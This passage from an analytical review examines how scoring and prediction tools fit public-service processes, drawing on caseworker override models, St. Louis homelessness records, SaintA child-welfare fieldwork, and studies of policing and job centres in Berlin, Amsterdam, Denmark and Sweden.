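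Agencies can also choose whole neighbourhoods or schools instead of predicting for individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a model by Shirali and colleagues in which individual targeting does better only when inequality between such units is low and the budget is high. If need is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, an address is most of the information an agency needs. Results vary in practice. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite research finding that Wisconsin's school dropout warning system could have delivered much of its value without individual predictions, but also a study of eviction prevention in which individual targeting did much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

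### When staff depart from the recommendation

All of these models assume that the agency does what the tool recommends. Suppose instead that caseworkers in the first example follow the tool for half of the places and fill the rest at random, which halves the tool's benefit. Persuading them to follow it for 60% of places would then help as much as raising explained variance from 20% to 29%. If caseworkers would follow a simpler or better-timed tool that much more often, the agency could accept a considerable loss of accuracy. This is probably the best argument the models provide for fitting tools to the process around them.

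The weak point is the assumption that caseworkers choose at random when they depart from the tool, since they often have information it lacks. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, go to the other extreme and assume that the caseworker knows exactly how much an override would help. The constraint in their model is the number of overrides, because vacancies are limited and a supervisor will tolerate only so many exceptions.

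In the model, a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period two households need the same place, and the default rule gives it to the one in greater need. Sometimes the other household would gain more from it. This misalignment happens half the time if need and potential gain are unrelated. The caseworker can then override the rule, but will have one fewer override left.

The best strategy is a threshold rule: the caseworker overrides when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. That value is how much more the caseworker can expect to achieve in the remaining periods with the override than without it. It falls as time runs out, and it is lower when the caseworker has many overrides left.

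The smallest interesting case has two periods and one override. Suppose the improvement a household gets from the place follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 weeks of stable housing, so that small improvements are common and large ones increasingly rare. With this distribution, when an override helps, the extra gain also averages 10 weeks.

1. In the second period there is no reason to save the override, so the caseworker uses it whenever it helps. That happens half the time, so a saved override is worth 5 weeks on average.
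2. In the first period, the caseworker should therefore override only for a gain of at least 5 weeks, which is half the scale of the distribution.
3. When an override would help, the chance that it helps by at least 5 weeks is about 61%. Since it would help only half the time, the caseworker overrides in the first period about 30% of the time.

This strategy gains 8.0 weeks on average. A caseworker who used the override at the first opportunity would gain 7.5 weeks, and one with no limit would gain 10.

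If the place is in a much better programme and improvements average 100 weeks, the threshold rises to 50 weeks, but the chance of passing it stays the same, so the caseworker still overrides 30% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. Multiplying every improvement by the same number multiplies the threshold by that number. Adding the same amount to every improvement changes nothing, because only the difference between households matters.

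The override rate does depend on how the gains from overrides are distributed. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, a good caseworker saves them for those few cases. With one such distribution, the first-period rate falls to about 20%. With 20 periods and five overrides, the caseworker holds most of them until the end. If the gains are more alike, the caseworker has little reason to wait and uses overrides at a nearly constant rate.

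Managers who monitor override rates could miss an office that needs a looser limit. Two offices could both have a rate of 30% in the first period, even though the limit of one override reduces stable housing by 2 weeks at one office and 20 weeks at the other. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that tools should help caseworkers judge when to use an override, as well as which cases deserve one. For instance, a tool could estimate how likely it is that a better use for the override will come up before the end of the month.

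Each override in the model takes a place from the household in greater need. The model treats this as a pure gain if the other household benefits more, which is an ethical assumption. An agency whose policy is to help the most vulnerable first might count the override as a loss.

### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is much scarcer. Because the caseworkers had no scoring tool at the time, the researchers trained a short decision tree to reproduce their usual choices. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction, as about 21% of placements did.

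The overrides in the data are therefore departures from habit rather than from software, and some may be ordinary decisions that the tree was too simple to predict. A much more flexible model still left about 19% of placements unexplained, so the tree's simplicity doesn't seem to account for most of the overrides.

Caseworkers responded to vacancies. They sometimes chose a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of this were 19% lower after a week in which departures from transitional housing were one standard deviation higher (about four more households). They were 16% higher after a similar rise in departures from shelters. Overrides in the other direction, from shelter to transitional housing, became less common when shelter beds opened up. They seemed to become more common when transitional places opened up, but that result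 could be due to chance.

The threshold rule predicts this, since overriding the tool has less of a downside when places are free. But almost any theory in which caseworkers notice vacancies predicts the same thing, as the paper acknowledges. Whether or not the threshold rule is right, a tool that ignores current vacancies would probably produce recommendations that staff want to override whenever vacancies change.

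The timing of overrides is harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday and 24% lower at weekends. They were also 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year starts. The model predicts such early use when gains are fairly similar in size, but according to the paper, staffing and intake schedules could explain the pattern equally well. If fewer staff work at weekends, harder cases may wait until Monday, and judgement is most likely to differ from routine in those cases. The paper also found no evidence that the link between spare capacity and overrides grew stronger over the fiscal year. The calendar results are therefore very weak support for the idea that caseworkers ration their overrides.

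*Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of the St. Louis system by Pokharel, Das and Fowler, found that caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. The households they moved up to more intensive help benefited significantly more than randomly chosen households would have, and there was no matching loss among those they moved down. If these findings are right, a tool that suppressed the overrides would have made the service worse by this measure, although it would have directed more help to the most vulnerable.

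### Duties, gaming and reactions

In these models an agency can turn away anyone below the cut-off, but real agencies often can't. If everyone who qualifies for a service is legally entitled to it, the agency can't choose its capacity, and a ranking affects only how long people wait. The models also leave out legal limits on data and the staff time needed to give reasons for decisions and handle appeals.

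Average welfare also may not show who loses. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. In the first section's housing example, 40 of the 300 applicants were in the top category and 60 were in the second. Suppose 150 applicants come from each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. The top category contains 30 people from A and 10 from B, and the second contains 20 from A and 40 from B. With 100 homes, each neighbourhood gets 50. With 50 homes, A gets about twice as many as B, and with 40 it gets three times as many. The tool applies the same rule to everyone, but residents of B may reasonably feel that the cuts fell on them. If the agency instead gave each category a fixed share of the homes, the ratio between the neighbourhoods would stay the same as the budget shrank.

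In the models, explained variance also stays fixed until the agency pays to improve it. In practice it can fall once people learn which survey answers affect their priority. If owning a television lowers a family's priority, some families will hide theirs. If such gaming cut explained variance from 20% to 15% in the first worked example, the service would do 13% less good, and the agency would have to serve 6% of people rather than 5% to make up for it. A rough tool based on facts that are hard to misreport could therefore be better than one that looks more accurate before launch.

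Staff also react to tools. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis that missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. So many alerts can tire staff and lead them to ignore the correct ones. A model that assumes staff do every extra screening with equal care would leave out this effect.

Caseworkers may also react to limits on overrides. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, a caseworker with no overrides left has to follow the default rule, but a real caseworker may still be able to change the answers that produce the score.

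## Four tools in one child-welfare agency

Theories and models can suggest where a tool will clash with the process around it, but not what staff do when it does. One detailed account comes from the researcher Devansh Saxena, who observed staff at SaintA, a non-profit child-welfare agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. SaintA is the agency from the first section where a tool recommended foster homes that seldom existed.

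SaintA serves about 900 families and 1,300 children under a contract with the state. State investigators look into reports of abuse or neglect and refer confirmed cases to the agency, which arranges services and foster care. Courts then decide whether a child goes home or moves permanently to adoptive parents or a legal guardian. Child-welfare workers call any of these outcomes "permanency".

Saxena and colleagues draw on interviews with 20 members of staff and on 55 meetings held between August 2019 and March 2020. In 15 of the meetings, staff planned for children who had entered care in the previous 45 days. The other 40 were permanency consultations, where a team reviews progress towards a permanent home about 5, 10 and 15 months into a case. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, by Saxena and Shion Guha, covers two years of fieldwork, with 80 meetings (25 for planning and 55 for permanency)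 and 20 interviews. Its interviewees match those in the earlier paper one for one in job title and years of experience. The two papers evidently share one set of interviews, so a finding that appears in both is not a replication.

### The ADMAPS framework

To compare the agency's tools, Saxena and colleagues developed a framework called ADMAPS, short for "algorithmic decision-making adapted for the public sector". It has three elements, each with three dimensions.

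- Human discretion consists of professional expertise, value judgements and heuristic decision-making. The last of these means using experience to pick out the few facts that matter most in a case.
- Bureaucratic processes have the three parts named in the first section: resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies.
- Algorithmic decision-making consists of the relevant data, the type of decision support and the degree of uncertainty about outcomes. Decision support is "predictive" if the tool produces an answer, such as a rate of pay, and "prescriptive" if it guides staff towards an action.

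The researchers recorded whether interviewees thought each tool had helped or harmed each dimension. This makes trade-offs easy to see, such as when a tool satisfies the law but leaves caseworkers no room for judgement. However, the nine dimensions don't include the effect on children and parents, so a tool could do well on all of them without helping a family.

All four tools are simple scoring tools, and 17 of the 20 interviewees didn't think of them as algorithms until the interviewer asked about their automated parts.

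### How CANS came to set foster parents' pay

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, has 104 items in eight domains. John Lyons designed it to help the people around a child communicate about the child's needs and plan services. In Wisconsin, CANS scores also determine which mental-health services a child should get, which of five levels of foster home is suitable, and how much the state pays the foster parents.

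The two papers describe this as repurposing, which is accurate relative to Lyons's original aim, but the state planned at least some of it. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*, state law required a standard tool for deciding the level of care, and the child-welfare department worked with Lyons to customise CANS. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2023) lists mental-health screening, service planning, placement and payment among the tool's official purposes. The trouble at SaintA therefore came from a tool that staff were using largely as the state intended.

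Foster parents' pay has three parts. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2011) explains in a letter to foster parents that the legislature sets a basic payment by the child's age, CANS determines a supplement, and the agency can add an exceptional payment under specific criteria. The department's *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)* gives the formula for the supplement. The state's computer system adds up certain items that the caseworker has rated 2 or 3, then multiplies the total by a set rate.

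Suppose Daniel, the boy from the first section, enters foster care under these rules. His caseworker rates six of the listed items at 2, and each adds $50 a month, so his foster mother gets a supplement of $300. She takes him to therapy, helps him make friends and gets him sleeping properly. Six months later, three of the ratings have fallen below 2, and her supplement drops to $150. The amounts are invented, but interviewees described this pattern. One supervisor said foster parents were "punished" for helping a child recover.

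Several features of the process then gave staff reasons to alter the scores:

1. Foster parents needed the money. Most interviewees considered the base rate low, and supervisors knew of foster parents who had given notice because they couldn't afford to keep a child.
2. The agency had few other good homes. If a placement ended, the child had to move again, and children who move repeatedly find it harder to form lasting relationships.
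3. Caseworkers had to repeat the assessment every six months, so even a stable placement faced a regular threat of lower pay.
4. A proper assessment can take hours and involves talking to teachers, relatives and others. With about 20 cases each, caseworkers usually spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers.
5. Caseworkers also had a deadline. Two data specialists said that yearly performance reviews took account of whether staff completed CANS on time.
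6. The exceptional payment offered a legitimate way to pay more, but it took extra time and a supervisor's approval. One supervisor said caseworkers were unlikely to think of it until they were filling in an assessment due the next day.

Raising a few scores was quicker and kept the child in place. Half of the interviewees said new caseworkers learned to do this from colleagues or through experience.

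Of the 20 interviewees, 18 (90%) recognised that staff altered scores to raise payments. That figure doesn't measure how many staff did so or how many assessments were false. Only two interviewees were case managers, the employees who deal directly with families, and neither paper compares recorded scores with an independent assessment. Still, people in different jobs gave the same account of a practice that reflects badly on their agency, and the data specialists described cases in which payments kept rising. The practice was very likely common, but the papers can't establish how common.

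Staff also changed the scores when CANS recommended a residential centre and every centre was full, so that the scores matched a place they could find. One child became severely ill around the holidays each year, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide care. CANS covers only the past 30 days of behaviour, so the team raised the child's scores in advance.

Both papers call these practices "gaming", but *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* argues that "repair work" is a better term, because caseworkers were trying to make the tool work for their clients. Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions. A programme director said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," and compared the practice to interpreting any other policy.

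This is persuasive when a caseworker adjusts a score to prevent a needless move, but less so for the foster parents who, according to staff, took in several children as a business and demanded the same "standard" rate for each. Even well-meant changes caused problems. Twelve interviewees said inflated scores led to unnecessary services, and a case manager described therapists asking a child who wasn't sad why he was so sad. The scores also became the official record of the child's mental health, which people used to judge progress and sometimes to decide on a move. Repair work that solved a caseworker's immediate problem could therefore mislead people who read the file later.

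Even perfect scoring wouldn't have solved the problem, because payments were tied to scores and good foster parents would still have lost money as children recovered. That link created an incentive to inflate scores, which the shortage of homes made hard to resist. An earlier study cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* suggests that incentives can also push scores down. It found that therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental-health needs with CANS. Therapists are medically trained to detect these needs and earn money by treating them, whereas each need meant more appointments for caseworkers to arrange.

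There is a good argument for the link. Caring for a child with severe needs takes more time and money, and without a supplement fewer people might accept such children. One supervisor pointed out that some standard is necessary. The state could keep the supplement but guarantee it for a year or two after a child improves, or have someone other than the caseworker do the scoring. Either change would cost money, and the studies tested neither, but both seem more promising than changing the 104 items.

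Publishing the formula may also have made CANS scores easier to alter, because caseworkers can see which items count towards payment. Designers often recommend this kind of transparency so that staff can understand and question a tool.

### 7ei and the meetings built around it

SaintA developed its own tool, called 7ei after the "seven essential ingredients" of trauma-informed care. Under this approach, staff ask what has happened to a child and how it affects the child's behaviour, as well as what the child is doing now. The agency had already adopted the approach, but its leaders worried that only some teams were practising it.

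A team discusses and scores a case on seven domains:

| Domain | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | What traumatic events the child has been through |
| Impact | How these events make it harder for the child to function |
| Perspective shift | Whether caregivers understand the link between trauma and behaviour |
| Regulation | What triggers severe distress, and what to do about it |
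| Relationships | Progress towards strong relationships |
| Reasons to be | The child's sense of identity, purpose and belonging |
| Caregiver capacity | Whether caregivers understand their role and have support |

Supervisors use the tool to watch how the score in each domain changes. If a child's regulation score falls, for instance, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do next. The tool doesn't combine the scores into a total or recommend a placement. Agency leaders resisted a single index because they thought people would be more likely to manipulate it.

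Teams also chose which domains to spend time on. Early in a case, they concentrated on what had happened to the child and how it had affected them. If a child had already moved several times, they spent longer on emotional regulation and on helping caregivers understand difficult behaviour. The resulting plans were often ordinary. One consultant said the answer could be a family picnic instead of another referral to therapy.

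Staff liked 7ei much more than CANS. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 thought it developed their professional expertise and 18 thought it gave a fuller picture of the child. But 11 said it added to an already heavy workload.

SaintA had put a lot of effort into making 7ei usable. It trained staff in trauma-informed care, provided specialist supervision and brought in a national expert. It also set up meetings where experienced colleagues helped caseworkers think through a case. Only one person in each meeting needed to know the detailed scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the family. The agency had a $450,000 grant to implement and evaluate the wider programme, according to SaintA's *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2022), and few agencies spend nearly that much on helping staff use a form.

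The meetings couldn't give staff authority over the courts. Caseworkers might help a mother complete every step of her plan, but the district attorney's office could still oppose her child's return because of her criminal record or past drug use. This frustrated interviewees, especially because they believed research had proved that their approach worked.

### What the study of 7ei tested

Staff often mentioned "the study" in meetings to argue that the courts should trust their judgement, but only the programme director could find a copy. The study was *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* by Topitzes, Grove and colleagues (2019). Saxena and colleagues wrongly describe it as independent and as proof that 7ei improves placement stability and permanency.

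James Topitzes, the lead author, was an evaluator from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The second author, Tim Grove, created 7ei, according to his UW-Milwaukee staff profile, *Tim Grove, MSW*. Christensen reports in *Grove at the forefront of push for trauma-informed care* that Grove was also SaintA's chief clinical officer. The study therefore had an author with a strong interest in a good result, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

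The researchers followed 598 children in Milwaukee County between 2013 and 2016. Two teams used the full programme, while two comparison teams used general trauma-informed strategies. SaintA's summary gives these results:

| Outcome | Programme | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to parents | 30% | 20% |
| Moved to a legal guardian | 14% | 6% |
| Adopted | 14% | 4% |

In the programme, 58% of children found a permanent home, against 30% in the comparison group. Children in the programme also had fewer placements outside their family home.

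The differences are large, but the children were divided among only four teams and the study wasn't a randomised trial. If one programme team had an unusually good supervisor, or dealt with more sympathetic judges, all of its children could have benefited. The study therefore provides much less information about the programme than you would expect from a sample of 598 children.

It contains even less about the scoring tool. Saxena and colleagues count 7ei scoring as one of the programme's four parts. SaintA lists training, assessments of children, a case-planning protocol and specialist supervision, but doesn't mention scoring separately. Any of these parts could explain the results, and it isn't clear that all the programme teams scored the seven domains the way Saxena later observed.

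Topitzes and colleagues also found that the programme was not associated with better child safety. SaintA's summary says the programme was meant to improve safety but leaves this result out of its findings. Permanency is usually good for children, but a quick return home is a success only if the home is safe.

Results from a similar programme are also mixed. *Trauma Informed Child Welfare Systems*, an evidence review, describes a Massachusetts project that compared regions with and without trauma-informed services over one year. Children in the regions with the services had fewer confirmed reports of maltreatment, but more reports overall and more placements outside the home. Overall, there is modest evidence that SaintA's whole programme helped children find permanent homes, and almost none about the effect of 7ei scoring itself.

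### Compulsory referrals to a specialist team

State policy required the Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool, which applied to foster children over ten. It grouped warning signs as at-risk, high-risk or confirmed. If a team ticked three or more at-risk signs, or any high-risk or confirmed sign, it had to refer the child to a specialist unit called HART. If it ticked only one or two at-risk signs, it kept monitoring the child.

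Many interviewees thought the list was useful for training. It included signs they hadn't considered, such as unexplained money or clothes and an older partner the child refuses to discuss. Supervisors sometimes went through it with new caseworkers to decide how to raise a concern without confronting the child.

They objected to the automatic referral. One team had worked for years with a 12-year-old boy who had been through sexual trauma. His behaviour matched several of the signs, so the team had to refer him even though they believed they already understood the cause. A teenage girl had a long-term boyfriend, and her case manager thought the referral was unnecessary. A referral also gave the child a new case manager, ending a relationship that might have offered some protection.

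According to 12 interviewees, HART received more referrals than it could handle. This could leave more children without help even if the tool found more victims. Suppose HART can work properly with 30 children a year. Without the tool, caseworkers refer 25 children, 10 of whom are victims of trafficking, and the unit helps all 10. With the tool, they refer 90, including 15 victims. If HART can't tell which children are victims and takes 30 cases at random, it will reach only about 5 of the 15. A real unit would choose better, but sorting through 90 referrals would take some time away from helping children.

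The papers don't report how many referrals HART received, how many were justified or how many victims staff would have missed without the tool. These numbers matter because a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed victim. Caseworkers who are sure they know a child can also be wrong, and lawmakers may have wanted an automatic rule for this reason. The interviews are fairly good evidence of overload, since a HART supervisor was among those who reported it, but weak evidence that the tool did more harm than good. The state could have kept the rule and given HART more staff, or let caseworkers discuss doubtful cases with HART before transferring them.

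### The form at the end of the meeting

The team used the Legal Permanency Status tool, which was also compulsory, to rate the child's placement as good, fair or poor and list obstacles to a permanent home. Federal law adds some urgency because states generally have to start ending parents' legal rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care.

In the earlier paper, teams used the tool at all 40 permanency consultations. In 35 of them, they left it until near the end and treated it as a requirement to complete after the real discussion. One supervisor let the permanency consultants score it however they liked.

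Interviewees found the categories vague, and some of the scoring rules produced strange results. A placement could become "good" because the court had set a hearing date, even though the case might take another three years to resolve. Many of the obstacles, such as delays in court, were also beyond the team's control. But eight interviewees thought the tool helped by reminding everyone of the deadline.

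A usage report would have shown perfect compliance with a tool that hardly affected the conversation. But the state may have wanted the tool mainly for its own purposes. Saxena and colleagues report that the state wanted the data to inform policy, but they don't report whether anyone used the data that way. If officials used the lists of obstacles to find out which courts were slowest, the form could have been worth a few minutes of each meeting.

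### What the percentages mean

Saxena and colleagues summarise the interviews in a table, where a plus sign marks the percentage of interviewees who reported a positive effect and a minus sign marks the percentage who reported a negative one.

| | CANS | 7ei | Anti-trafficking | Permanency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional expertise | −80 | +85 | +70 | +40 |
| Value judgements | −75 | +70 | −75 | −60 |
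| Heuristic decisions | −80 | +85 | −75 | −60 |
| Relevant data | −70 | +90 | +65, −75 | −65 |
| Type of decision support | −90 | +85 | −75 | −60 |
| Uncertainty | −70 | +80 | −75 | −65 |
| Resources and constraints | +40, −70 | +60 | −60 | −65 |
| Administration and training | +40, −80 | +75, −55 | +65, −60 | −80 |
| Laws and policies | +80 | −65 | +60 | +65 |

Each interviewee accounts for five percentage points, so 75% and 80% differ by one person. Some of the figures are also unreliable. The paper gives 80% alongside a count of 18 interviewees, which would be 90%.

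Many interviewees commented on tools they didn't use in their daily work. An appendix shows that 14 of the 20 used CANS and only 6 used the permanency tool. Sixteen were indifferent to how the agency ran the permanency tool, so at least 10 of those 16 didn't use it. They may have seen it often enough in meetings to judge, but their views are weaker evidence than those of regular users.

The row on laws and policies measures something different from the others. A positive figure there means that interviewees recognised the state's requirement to use a tool, and many of them resented that requirement. It therefore makes little sense to score each tool by adding up its column.

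The researchers didn't interview children, parents or foster parents, so everything the papers report about greedy foster parents or unnecessary therapy comes from staff. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) later analysed case notes from the same agency in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, and found patterns of everyday work that the earlier observations had missed, some of it beyond caseworkers' job duties. Other states have different rules and pay systems, so the problems with CANS are a reason to look for similar ones elsewhere, but not to assume that every agency has them.

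### Explaining the difference between CANS and 7ei

Saxena and colleagues conclude that tools should support staff's judgement and match the bureaucratic process, and turn this into design guidelines. The contrast between CANS and 7ei fits their conclusion, but the two tools differed in many ways at once. The state imposed CANS, while SaintA created 7ei. Caseworkers often completed CANS alone and in a hurry, whereas teams discussed 7ei with expert help. CANS scores also determined someone's income.

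Like 7ei, the permanency tool tracked a case over time, left the decision to people and came up in team meetings, and no foster parent's pay depended on it. Staff were still indifferent to it, so these features aren't enough to make a tool useful. Among the remaining differences, SaintA controlled 7ei and provided support, and teams could act on many of the problems they discussed. Four tools are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

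SaintA based 7ei on an approach the agency already valued, then created meetings and supervision to suit the tool. This is closer to changing tool and process together, as Trist and his colleagues recommended for coal mines, than to fitting a tool to the existing process. If another agency bought the seven-domain form without the meetings, its staff might well fill it in during the last five minutes.

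Staff preferred 7ei to CANS. Interviewees asked why they had to keep using CANS when 7ei seemed to produce better results, and 13 of them were frustrated that 7ei had no legal status. It suited how the agency wanted to work, but staff couldn't use it to authorise a payment, and courts didn't have to consider it. CANS had this authority, though it fitted the agency's resources and routines badly. SaintA also had little chance to make a case for changing CANS, because the agency had to record its case data in the state's system but couldn't download the data to study its own practice.

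Even so, 7ei couldn't simply have replaced CANS. The state needs a way to pay foster parents that treats similar children alike across many agencies, and 7ei, a conversation with no total score, doesn't provide one. If the state had turned 7ei into a payment formula, staff would have had the same reasons to alter its numbers as they had with CANS. Much of its popularity may have come from how little depended on those numbers.

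A better test would compare teams that use 7ei and hold the meetings, teams that use 7ei without the meetings, and teams that hold the meetings without any scoring. SaintA can no longer run this test among its own teams because it has since extended the model to all of its child-welfare case management.

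## Field studies comparing agencies and services

SaintA is a single agency in Wisconsin, so its staff's trouble with scoring tools could come from the state's rules or from the agency's own habits. Studies of other services can show whether similar trouble occurs elsewhere, and comparing two agencies with similar tools can show how much depends on the agency. Giest and Klievink (2022) note in *More than a digital system* that comparative studies are rare in this field, and most rely on a small number of interviews.

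### Two police forces with similar software

Some police forces use predictive policing software, which estimates from past records where crime is likely to happen next. In 2021, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels published a comparison of two such forces, in Berlin and Amsterdam. They chose these forces because they were dissimilar organisations using similar technology. They interviewed people at several levels of each force and read its policy documents. *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French-language summary from Université Laval, describes their findings.

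Berlin's system, KrimPro, divided the city into 4,500 zones of 400 by 400 metres and computed a daily burglary-risk score for each. High-scoring zones kept a high-risk label for three days. A staff unit sent colour-coded maps to the local stations as PDF files. Officers there had no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, but they felt strong pressure to follow it. People in the force disagreed about whether it made police work more effective.

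Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) also produced a coloured map, but the map went to intelligence specialists, who could choose which types of crime it displayed. They combined it with what they already knew and wrote weekly advisory reports and daily briefings for officers on the street. Most of the force never saw the software. Managers insisted that the specialists use CAS but, unlike Berlin's managers, didn't monitor compliance. Most interviewees thought CAS helped them, though a few specialists saw no added value.

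Meijer and his colleagues call the Berlin system an "algorithmic cage" because it strengthened managers' existing control, and the Amsterdam system an "algorithmic colleague" because it supported professional judgement. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021), a separate analysis of Berlin, also found that KrimPro centralised control over police work. Two of its three authors worked on the comparison too, so it is not independent confirmation.

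The contrast is good evidence that this kind of software doesn't by itself determine how much discretion officers keep. But it is also a problem for the view that tools should fit the existing process, because KrimPro arguably fitted Berlin quite well. The force cared about compliance, and a fixed map gave managers a way to check it. Designers who had carefully studied the Berlin police and tried to match a tool to them might have built something very similar.

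The two tools were also less alike than they sound. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the later version of CAS, which divided each police team's area into 125-metre squares. One Berlin zone covered about ten times as much ground as one of these squares. The model estimated risk from the number of recent crimes in or near a square and the number of known suspects living nearby, and users could map up to four types of crime. A specialist can interpret a map with settings, while an officer given a PDF of high-risk zones can do little except decide whether to go there. The design of the software may therefore explain part of the difference between cage and colleague.

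Another part of the difference may come from who used the system. The people who experienced CAS as a colleague were those Amsterdam paid to interpret its predictions. A patrol officer briefed in Amsterdam might have felt no freer than one given a map in Berlin.

### Advice before the decision

Police officers in Berlin had no say in which part of their work KrimPro would affect. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, a study of Danish job placement, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked caseworkers which parts of their work an algorithm should affect. At a workshop in 2019, about 35 caseworkers from different public services discussed a fictional jobseeker, a 40-year-old with IT training, two children, arthritis and early signs of depression, who goes from being "job-ready" to being unfit for work. They then voted on whether an algorithm should make each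 of four decisions in the case, advise on it, or have no role.

| Decision | Algorithm decides | Algorithm advises | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to switch to an easier internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Of the 86 votes, 66 were for having the algorithm give advice and 10 were for letting it decide. Nine of those 10 concerned requests for medical records, which many caseworkers considered routine.

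Caseworkers often wanted the software to help them persuade other people. A medical assessment costs the job centre money and needs a manager's approval, so they hoped that a recommendation from the software would strengthen their request. They also wanted to be able to tell a jobseeker that most people in the same position had benefited from a particular internship. Some wanted help understanding what a doctor had written. One imagined a prompt, like the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office, pointing out that a client had failed to complete any of nine internships. He didn't want the advice archived, because he was still the specialist responsible for the decision.

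Caseworkers at SaintA already used CANS scores as leverage, raising them to get a foster parent more money. The Danish caseworkers hoped for a legitimate way to do something similar. But if the software recommends against an assessment, the manager has a new reason to refuse the caseworker's request for one. A jobseeker may also find it hard to argue with a statement about what helped most people, even when arthritis makes their case unusual. A tool could therefore fit the caseworker's negotiations well and still weaken the jobseeker's position. The researchers in the Danish study sat in on six meetings between caseworkers and jobseekers, but they interviewed only the caseworkers.

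The researchers then interviewed four caseworkers and a manager from job centres and found that the "routine" request for medical records was not always routine. It often was for clients with arthritis. But one caseworker had recently met a new client in a psychiatric hospital, and in some such cases there is little to request because the doctors are still making a diagnosis. Other people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a shrinking company or a quarrel with the boss. Caseworkers interviewed later by telephone added that a jobseeker may take the request as a sign of distrust, so it is important to choose the right moment.

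Final decisions were harder still to hand over, because caseworkers used them to manage what would happen next. One caseworker had a client whose years of cannabis use didn't in themselves exempt her from having to apply for jobs. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway so that she could concentrate on treatment. The caseworker expected that otherwise the client would either never get to rehab or miss her job centre appointments and have to be sanctioned. The official record would show sick leave but perhaps not the reasoning, and a model trained on many such records could learn that the woman was ill.

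These interviews cast doubt on the votes. Nobody at the workshop had objected to software that helped decide on medical records, and designers who relied on the votes alone might have automated the request. Only nine or ten of the participants had worked in a job centre, so most were voting on a job they hadn't done. Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify a decision when they think about it in the abstract, and suggest that designers might do better to keep AI away from the moment of decision altogether.

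Some participants also worried that the advice would be so convenient that, with up to 50 clients each, they might accept it without thinking. One compared this to a person who has always used GPS and can't find the way around Copenhagen without it. Another thought caseworkers would consult each other less if the software gave the advice they now got from colleagues.

Denmark's labour-market agency had already introduced a tool that predicted a newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment. According to Flügge and colleagues, caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear to them and to the people it described. This was probably because the caseworkers were making decisions about records, internships and sick leave, and knowing that someone will probably be out of work for a year doesn't settle any of these. Critics of a similar profiling tool in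 Austria complained that its developers had ignored how it would fit into caseworkers' daily work and their meetings with jobseekers.

The Danish study doesn't report how often caseworkers overrode the prediction, and that rate would be hard to interpret. If caseworkers accepted the prediction for 95 out of 100 jobseekers, they might have agreed with it, or they might have left it unchanged because it made no difference to what they did next. To tell these apart, the agency would need to know whether people with the same circumstances but different predictions received different help.

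### Changing the work to suit the software

The obvious remedy for a tool designed around the wrong question is to involve staff in its design. *Unpacking the digitalisation of public services* (Andersson, Hallin and Ivory, 2021) describes what happened when a Swedish municipality did this. One of the researchers followed the project for two years, observed four meetings and other key events, interviewed 15 staff members, and interviewed the project manager four times.

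The municipality wanted to automate the processing of applications for safety alarms, which are wrist-worn buttons that let elderly people call home-care staff if they fall. It chose robotic process automation, software that imitates what a person does on screen and can therefore move data between systems that don't communicate. The software was meant to take over the case officer's role in these applications, which goes further than decision support. It needs an exact list of steps, which the municipality had never written.

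In workshops, case officers wrote each thing they did on a sticky note, and a process leader put the notes in order on a whiteboard. One officer said that she did several steps "in one go". The leader arranged them in a line anyway, because the software would need a sequence. No officer wrote a note about calming or supporting an applicant, although this was also part of their work.

Later, an officer pointed out that the online form would replace a conversation with the applicant. Talking about an alarm sometimes reveals that the applicant hasn't eaten for four days or keeps falling over, and the officer can then suggest other help. The project manager proposed putting information about other services in a text box on the form. This would help applicants who already knew what they needed, but the officer was talking about people who didn't. The process leader asked whether the change would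 make anything worse for the officers themselves. "No not to us," one replied, and a unit manager added, "For the individual possibly." The design went ahead without the conversation because the software couldn't conduct one with applicants.

Andersson and colleagues conclude that the municipality redesigned the work and the service to suit the supposed limits of the technology. The first detailed description of the process was the list of steps written for the software, so an evaluator who later compared the software with that description would find an almost perfect match.

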